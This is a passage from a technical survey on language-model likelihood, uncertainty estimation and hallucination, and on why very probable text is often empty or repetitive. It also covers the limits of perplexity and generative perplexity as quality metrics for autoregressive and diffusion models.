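Average likelihood gave some indication of correctness for every model, but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest token probability was a much better indicator for that model, as one would expect if averaging hides a single doubtful token. The third score is the share of ten additional programs that Gemini 2.5 Flash judged equivalent to the first, so it needs many more model calls than reading off probabilities.

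Other work on code is consistent with this. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) reports that entropy-based measures outperformed log-probabilities alone on LiveCodeBench, the source of these Python problems. *Code-MUE* (2026) runs the sampled programs and compares their behaviour, on the grounds that token probabilities may not capture uncertainty about the whole program.

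Calibration can also be very poor. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) measured how closely confidence matched the share of programs that were secure. The calibration error was about 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.07 for self-consistency. Fluent code consists mostly of predictable tokens, so its average token probability can be close to 1 even if the program has a security flaw. The study recommends asking the model to state its confidence in words. That advice may not apply to other coding tasks. Bouchard and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Spiess and colleagues in which token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence.

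### Semantic entropy

Agreement between samples works better than likelihood partly because it ignores wording. If a model would answer a question with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital is Paris", each with a probability of one third, every answer looks uncertain although the model has no doubt about the city. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this. A program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and computes

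semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the share of the probability in group c. The three answers about Paris form one group, so the semantic entropy is 0. Three different dates with a probability of one third each form three groups and give 1.10 nats. The entropy of the exact strings is 1.10 nats in both cases.

Grouping is difficult for code. The usual method uses a language-inference model to test whether each answer implies the other, but Bouchard and colleagues found that these models put most programs in a single group, even when they did different things. They replaced this test with the equivalence judgements described above, and the resulting semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 on the Python problems. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools programs from several models before computing the entropy, and reports a stronger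 correlation with correctness.

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares semantic entropy with mean token entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distributions. Mean token entropy is the expected log-perplexity of text sampled straight from the model. The target was a problem's difficulty, measured by the share of other models that failed to solve it, rather than the model's own correctness. The table gives the rank correlations on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

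| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to seven rewordings of the problem | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Length again did as well as more elaborate measures. Token entropy still correlated less with difficulty than the other signals did when Bao and colleagues looked only at problems the model had solved. Its average correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for semantic entropy. The comparison is slightly uneven because the token entropy averages cover eight models and the semantic entropy averages cover only four.

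### Wording and facts in the same score

In a factual statement, a few tokens state the fact and many others only supply the wording. Suppose two 20-token sentences each contain one token that states a year. In the first, the year has a probability of 0.9 and the other tokens have 0.7 each. In the second, the year has a probability of 0.1 and the other tokens have 0.8 each because the wording is more conventional. The second sentence has the lower perplexity, 1.39 against 1.41, even though its year is one-ninth as probable as the year in the first.

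Perplexity and factual accuracy can also diverge between models. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single example. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy, and had the models write articles from the titles. An automatic checker split each text into separate claims and compared them with the original article.

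On science topics, 56.1% of claims were correct without privacy protection and 53.6% with it, a small but statistically significant difference, even though the private model often had the lower average perplexity on a topic. For articles on recent AI products, the figures were 37.7% and 33.8%, which was not a significant difference. Human annotators of 30 AI articles also found more unsupported claims in the private model's text.

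The noise flattened the model's next-token distributions, which may have moved probability from the right fact to wrong alternatives while leaving the general style of an article intact. This experiment compares two models, so it doesn't show whether the claims to which a single model assigns higher probability are more likely to be true.

### Why a calibrated model still makes factual errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads to factual errors even if every statement in the training data is true. Their proof turns the model into a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The test set is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors picked at random. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number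 of errors. Then

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the probability they have in the training distribution. The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose the classifier accepts a share s of the errors. Each has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these errors with a total probability of at least s.
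2. Suppose it also rejects a share r of the valid test statements. The rejected statements then have a probability of r in the data, and at least r − δ under the model.
3. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because each rejected one has at most 1/|E|. The rest belongs to errors.
4. The model's error rate is therefore at least s + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The misclassification rate is (s + r)/2, because each half of the test set counts equally.

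The bound matters most for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model that has to name a date can only guess, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365. The share of facts that appear exactly once is a standard estimate of how much the data leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays.

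A model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an admission of ignorance. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose changing how the main benchmarks score uncertain answers. If a wrong answer lost one point, for example, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%.

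*Innovation* (2026) adopts an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala and points out that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the document distribution can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. The 2025 paper generalises the framework to let V include true statements that the training distribution never produces. But the result still concerns how well a model fits its documents, and its δ compares probabilities with how often text occurs, not with whether the text is true.

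The argument also doesn't imply that factual errors are impossible to detect. A calibrated model that guesses a birthday gives each date a low probability, so a program could withhold the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. Semantic entropy would flag such an answer. The classifier in the proof is weaker evidence that errors can be detected, because it only has to reject errors picked at random. The errors a model writes are the ones it gives more probability, and these are harder to tell from facts.

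### Confident errors and post-training

Neither likelihood nor agreement can detect an error that the model has learned as fact. In the earlier example of a misconception that 90% of texts repeat, the semantic entropy of the model's answers is only 0.33 nats. Ramesh and colleagues report that differentially private models tended to repeat the same false claims. Agreement between those models' samples could therefore be misleading too.

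A model can be equally confident when it has misread a document. Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues warn in *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) that a model may misunderstand a program's business logic and still write a fluent, highly probable summary. Their system gives perplexity 20% to 40% of the weight in its basic confidence score and relies mainly on whether summaries by different models agree. Comparing summaries can catch one model's mistake, but not a misunderstanding that the models share.

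Post-training can make a model more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a calibrated model gives its preferred answers to yes-or-no questions a probability of 60%. If training has the same effect as raising the probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 (α = 4), the 60% rises to 84%, but the preferred answers are still right only 60% of the time. Karan and Du saw strong sharpening after reinforcement learning, with the model's answers heavily concentrated among those to which the base model gave the highest probabilities.

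The results of Zhou, Tan and colleagues suggest that likelihood may also become less useful for choosing answers after reinforcement learning. On MATH, InternLM2-Math-Plus scored 3.6 points lower when its most probable solution was selected than when the answer was chosen by voting. The gap was 10.8 points for DeepSeekMath-RL, which had gone through reinforcement learning. The two models differ in other ways, so this training may not be the cause of the larger gap.

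Developers can often fix a model's calibration by fitting a curve that maps its probabilities to the accuracy observed on questions with known answers. This does not make the probabilities any better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because a curve that always rises keeps the answers in the same order and so leaves the AUROC unchanged.

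## Why very probable text can be poor text

Unlike a mathematics answer, which is right or wrong, a story or translation can be good in many ways, and readers have to judge it. For such text, higher probability goes with better quality only up to a point, and the most probable texts are often empty or repetitive.

### The most probable sequence is untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But its probability is about 7 × 10⁻²³, so it almost never occurs. There are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences with exactly 60 heads, and about 97% of the time, 100 tosses produce between 50 and 70 heads.

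Under a model that knows the coin's true chances, the sequence of 100 heads has a perplexity of 1.67. A sequence with 60 heads has a perplexity of 1.96, which is the exponential of the coin's entropy. Judging sequences by low perplexity would therefore favor 100 heads over every realistic result. Sequences whose average negative log-probability matches the entropy form what information theorists call the typical set. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) places human writing in this set, between complete predictability and randomness.

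### Empty translations

Translation programs have usually used beam search, which extends a fixed number of the most probable partial translations at each step and can miss the most probable complete translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search program that always finds it. Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so the program can drop any partial translation that is less probable than a complete one it has already found. They tested the program on 2,169 English sentences and scored the German output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

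| Search method | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty. Suppose a model gives a 0.1% probability to stopping immediately, which produces an empty output, and a 75% probability to each token of a good 30-token translation. The whole translation has a probability of 0.018%, less than a fifth of the empty output's. The model would still produce an empty output only once in a thousand samples, because the rest of the probability is spread over very many translations.

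A larger model preferred the empty output for 25.8% of the sentences. Length accounts for most of the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced the output to have the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search on the same sentences. They also divided the log-probability by the length, which amounts to choosing the translation with the lowest perplexity. The lengths became normal, but exact search scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search.

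Later models behave similarly. In an example from *MAP's not dead yet* (2023), the most probable output of a model translating a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand was empty, with a probability of 0.04%. Among translations of a fixed length, the most probable were good, at least for short sentences. The most probable outputs of the general-purpose model LLaMA-7B often had other defects. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the most probable answer from versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions was usually good if it was not empty. Empty answers were more common for open-ended requests, where the probability is split among more acceptable answers.

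### Repetition and nucleus sampling

In open-ended writing, the usual failure is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens and measured each continuation's perplexity under the same model. They counted a continuation as a loop if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

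| Text | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 6.9 | 0.8% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, 95% | 13.1 | 0.4% |

For most phrases that Holtzman and colleagues tested, each repetition raised the probability of another, so a program that searches for probable text is likely to keep repeating the phrase.

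Sampling from all tokens has the opposite problem. Tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens each have a tiny probability, but together they are likely enough that one occasionally appears, and it can make the text that follows incoherent. Nucleus sampling removes them by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 16% and the threshold is 95%, nucleus sampling keeps all three and rescales them to 52%, 31% and 17%. When many continuations are reasonable, it may keep hundreds of tokens.

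Holtzman and colleagues argue that a good decoding method should match the perplexity of human text instead of minimising perplexity. Nucleus sampling came closest to the human value and also scored highest on HUSE, a measure that combines human ratings with model probabilities. However, they had to adjust the HUSE test because nucleus sampling discards tokens, which would otherwise have put its score near zero.

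Very probable text may be poor because people avoid stating the obvious. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the training objective instead. They added a penalty for probable repetitions, which made the output less repetitive without worsening perplexity. Two models can therefore predict human text about equally well and still differ in how much they repeat themselves. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) lists several other proposed explanations and concludes that the main cause is hard to identify.

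Beam search still does poorly in newer human ratings. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports 300 ratings on a scale of 1 to 5, in which beam search averaged 2.00, the lowest of the methods. Contrastive search, which avoids tokens too similar to the preceding text, averaged 2.30, and human text averaged 3.26.

### Human ratings rise and then fall with probability

Finding where quality begins to decline requires comparing texts with a wide range of probabilities. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowd workers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers call the likelihood trap. For the study's 30-token continuations, a log-probability of −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.

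One of their prompts was a complaint about a company's phone menu.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity, if 30 tokens long |
|---|---|---|
| Random names and characters | −229 | 2,100 |
| A sensible continuation of the complaint | −86 | 18 |
| A few new words, then the prompt again | −23 | 2.2 |

Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were beyond the turning point, so ordinary sampling rarely produces text that is very probable but poor. Searching for the most probable text, however, leads directly to it. Low probability is therefore a better reason to reject a text than high probability is to select one. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for mathematics and question answering.

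Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that sharpens the probabilities of complete texts by raising them to a power, then discards texts beyond the turning point. Readers preferred the output of ordinary token-by-token methods. Karan and Du later applied almost the same sharpening to mathematics problems, and it greatly improved accuracy. Their models were much newer than GPT-2, so the type of task may explain only part of the difference in results.

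### Perplexity as a fluency score

Researchers often score the fluency of a text by its perplexity under a separate, general-purpose model. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, tested this method with GPT-2 Large on 2,786 passages from well-edited Wikipedia articles. A good fluency score should be similar for all the passages, and damaging a passage should make its score worse.

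The perplexity scores depended heavily on length. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, while longer ones scored much lower. One sentence about the emperor Nero scored 77 and the next scored 188, but the two together scored only 61, because the first sentence makes the second easier to predict.

Meaningless repetition usually improved the score.

| Change to the passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
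|---|---|---|
| None | 412 | – |
| Last token repeated once | 235 | 70% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 36 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A few passages with extremely high perplexities dominate the averages, so repeating the last token lowered the average even though perplexity rose for 70% of the passages. The last column is more informative, and shows that repeating ten tokens even once almost always lowered perplexity.

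Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280 in a slightly different sample. A final full stop is easy to predict, so including it lowers the average loss per token. If nine words have a perplexity of 50 and the full stop has a probability of 90%, the sentence has a perplexity of 34 with the full stop and 50 without it. Few readers would consider the sentence much less fluent without the full stop.

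Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared ways of making newer models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families write about a chosen concept. The methods included prompts, fine-tuning and steering, which changes a model's internal activations as it writes. They used one language model to measure the perplexity of the results and a larger one to rate their fluency from 0 to 2.

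Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was 0. Repetitive text had low perplexity because it was predictable. For example, a model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". Fluent, original phrases tended to raise perplexity. One came from a fine-tuned model, which described a sound as "like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

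The researchers checked the judge by rating about 1,200 texts themselves, and their fluency scores matched the judge's for 85% of them. Perplexity may still contain information about fluency despite the correlation of 0. If quality first rises and then falls with probability, as in the ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues, the rise and the fall can cancel out in the correlation.

A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. It worked because most of the bad texts were repetitive. Macocco and colleagues warn that it may miss subtler faults, and a random list of different words would get a perfect score.

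### Generative perplexity in diffusion models

Fluency scores matter most for diffusion language models, whose perplexity on human text is hard to compute. Researchers instead sample text from these models and report its generative perplexity, which is its perplexity under another model, usually GPT-2 Large.

Franca and Tong (2026) show in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* that a generator gets the best possible score by always writing the scoring model's most probable text. If the scoring model is the coin from earlier, a generator that copies it perfectly has a generative perplexity of 1.96, while one that writes only heads has 1.67. Generative perplexity also depends on the generator's divergence from the scoring model. This doesn't prevent the problem, because the divergence penalises text that the scoring model finds improbable but doesn't penalise a generator for leaving out other text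 the scoring model could have written.

This weakness led to false conclusions about actual models. Several papers had reported that masked diffusion models beat left-to-right models on generative perplexity. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced the advantage to rounding. The programs chose each token as follows:

1. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for every possible token.
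2. Compute g = −ln(−ln u).
3. Add g to the token's log-probability.
4. Pick the token with the highest total.

Gumbel-max sampling draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each token, adds g = −ln(−ln u) to the token's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. With exact arithmetic, this picks each token with the right probability. But the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, so g can't exceed about 16.6, and a very improbable token can't get the high g it would need to be picked.

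Diffusion models are especially vulnerable because each step reveals few tokens. With 2,048 steps, a hidden position has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being revealed in the first step, so a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should appear there in that step about once in 20 million attempts. According to a formula that Zheng and colleagues derive, it appears only about 30% as often as it should. More steps make this worse. With 50,000 steps, generative perplexity fell below 15, and one text consisted largely of the word "lane".

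The entropy in the next table is unigram entropy, which is calculated from how often each token occurs in a text. It is low if a text keeps using the same few tokens.

| Random numbers | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 31.2 | 5.17 |
| 64-bit | 126.1 | 5.66 |
| 64-bit, capped at the 32-bit maximum | 28.6 | 5.12 |

Each row is based on only eight texts, but the differences are large, and the last row confirms that the cap is the cause. With correct sampling, the masked models had a generative perplexity of about 100, compared with less than 40 for a left-to-right model. Later work such as *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) uses 64-bit numbers for this reason.

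A lower generative perplexity can also accompany a real improvement. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, deliberately sharpened the sampling of MDLM, a masked diffusion model, with a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit numbers. At 64 steps, generative perplexity fell from 155 to 41. A judge model's quality rating rose from 4.69 to 5.00 out of 10, and its rating for variety of content rose from 8.28 to 8.79. Sharpening probably helps because MDLM draws the tokens revealed in the same step independently, so it can combine "New" with "Angeles". Such mismatches become rarer when each draw favours the most probable tokens.

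They then compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model designed to produce good text in few steps. In the table, the perplexity lead is MDLM's generative perplexity divided by DiDi-Instruct's, and the quality lead is MDLM's rating minus DiDi-Instruct's.

| Steps | Sampling | DiDi-Instruct's perplexity lead | MDLM's quality lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Standard | 4.6× | 0.00 |
| 64 | Standard | 3.8× | 0.20 |
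| 256 | Standard | 3.5× | 1.50 |
| 1,024 | Standard | 3.3× | 0.77 |
| 16 | Sharpened | 2.3× | 1.19 |
| 64 | Sharpened | 2.2× | 0.41 |
| 256 | Sharpened | 1.8× | 0.72 |
| 1,024 | Sharpened | 1.5× | 1.06 |

Across both scoring models, DiDi-Instruct's perplexity was 1.5 to 4.7 times lower than MDLM's. The judge still preferred MDLM in seven of the eight comparisons and rated the two equally in the other. It also rated MDLM's texts as more varied in all eight. DiDi-Instruct often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, which makes a text more predictable but not better.

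The judge, gpt-oss-120b, is a language model, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people need to validate its ratings further. Each comparison used only 40 texts per model, so a quality lead of 0.20 may be noise. The experiment shows that much better perplexity does not guarantee a higher rating from an automatic judge, but it does not show that human readers would prefer MDLM.

### Reporting entropy as well

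The most common remedy is to report unigram entropy alongside generative perplexity, so that readers can spot repetitive output. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Generative Frontiers* why one pair of these values is not enough. Lowering a generator's true entropy by 0.3 nats per token reduces its generative perplexity by 26%, with no change in its divergence from the scoring model. Small changes in temperature completely changed the ranking of three diffusion models, although all their unigram entropies looked reasonable.

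Pynadath and colleagues recommend testing each model at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy. Models can then be compared at the same entropy, ideally that of human text, which averages about 5.4 nats in their web corpus. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly raises its own model's temperature until the entropy is comparable to that of the other models.

The comparison assumes that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as true entropy does, which is measured over all the texts a model could write. That assumption can fail badly. Franca and Tong built a generator called Periodic-400 that repeats the 400 most common tokens in order. It produces the same text every time, so its true entropy is zero, but its unigram entropy is higher than that of human text.

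Amin and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with scores computed on one text at a time. A generator that can write only two texts can achieve any optimal combination of two such averages. For example, if the average entropy must be 5.4, the generator can alternate between a highly predictable text with an entropy of 5.2 and another with an entropy of 5.6.

### Comparing distributions and asking judges

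MAUVE (Pillutla et al., 2021) compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. It uses a language model to convert each text into a vector, then sorts the vectors into clusters and compares the share of human texts in each cluster with the share of generated texts. The score is close to 1 if the shares match and close to 0 if the two collections fall into different clusters. A generator that writes the same good text every time scores badly, because most clusters contain none of its texts.

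| Source of the texts | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy (nats) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human web text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| CoBit-M (diffusion) | 19.3 | 5.39 | 0.307 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |

CoBit-M had the lowest generative perplexity of the trained models, but its texts were unusually similar to one another, and it ranked last among those models overall on the distribution measures. MDLM's generative perplexity was more than five times as high, but its MAUVE score was much better.

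Results from such comparisons depend on the model that produces the vectors. When Franca and Tong replaced that model, the diffusion model ELF-M dropped from second place to ninth. MAUVE also needs suitable human texts, which is why Macocco and colleagues did not use it. It does not measure the quality of an individual text.

Franca and Tong had nine people compare 300 pairs of 35-word openings from twelve trained generators and real web text. The best of four model judges had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings of the generators, and another had almost none. In the values Franca and Tong list, low generative perplexity had a correlation of 0.66 with high human ratings, so it ranked the twelve generators about as well as the best judge did. That judge did better on deliberate nonsense, ranking Periodic-400 last, while generative perplexity ranked it second.

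Short openings are a limited test, because repetition often starts later. The human raters preferred two of the diffusion models to real web text. Longer samples would help reveal repetition within a text, but a judge that reads one text at a time can't notice that a generator always writes the same thing. Amin and colleagues therefore show their judge eight texts at once and ask it to group those with similar content.
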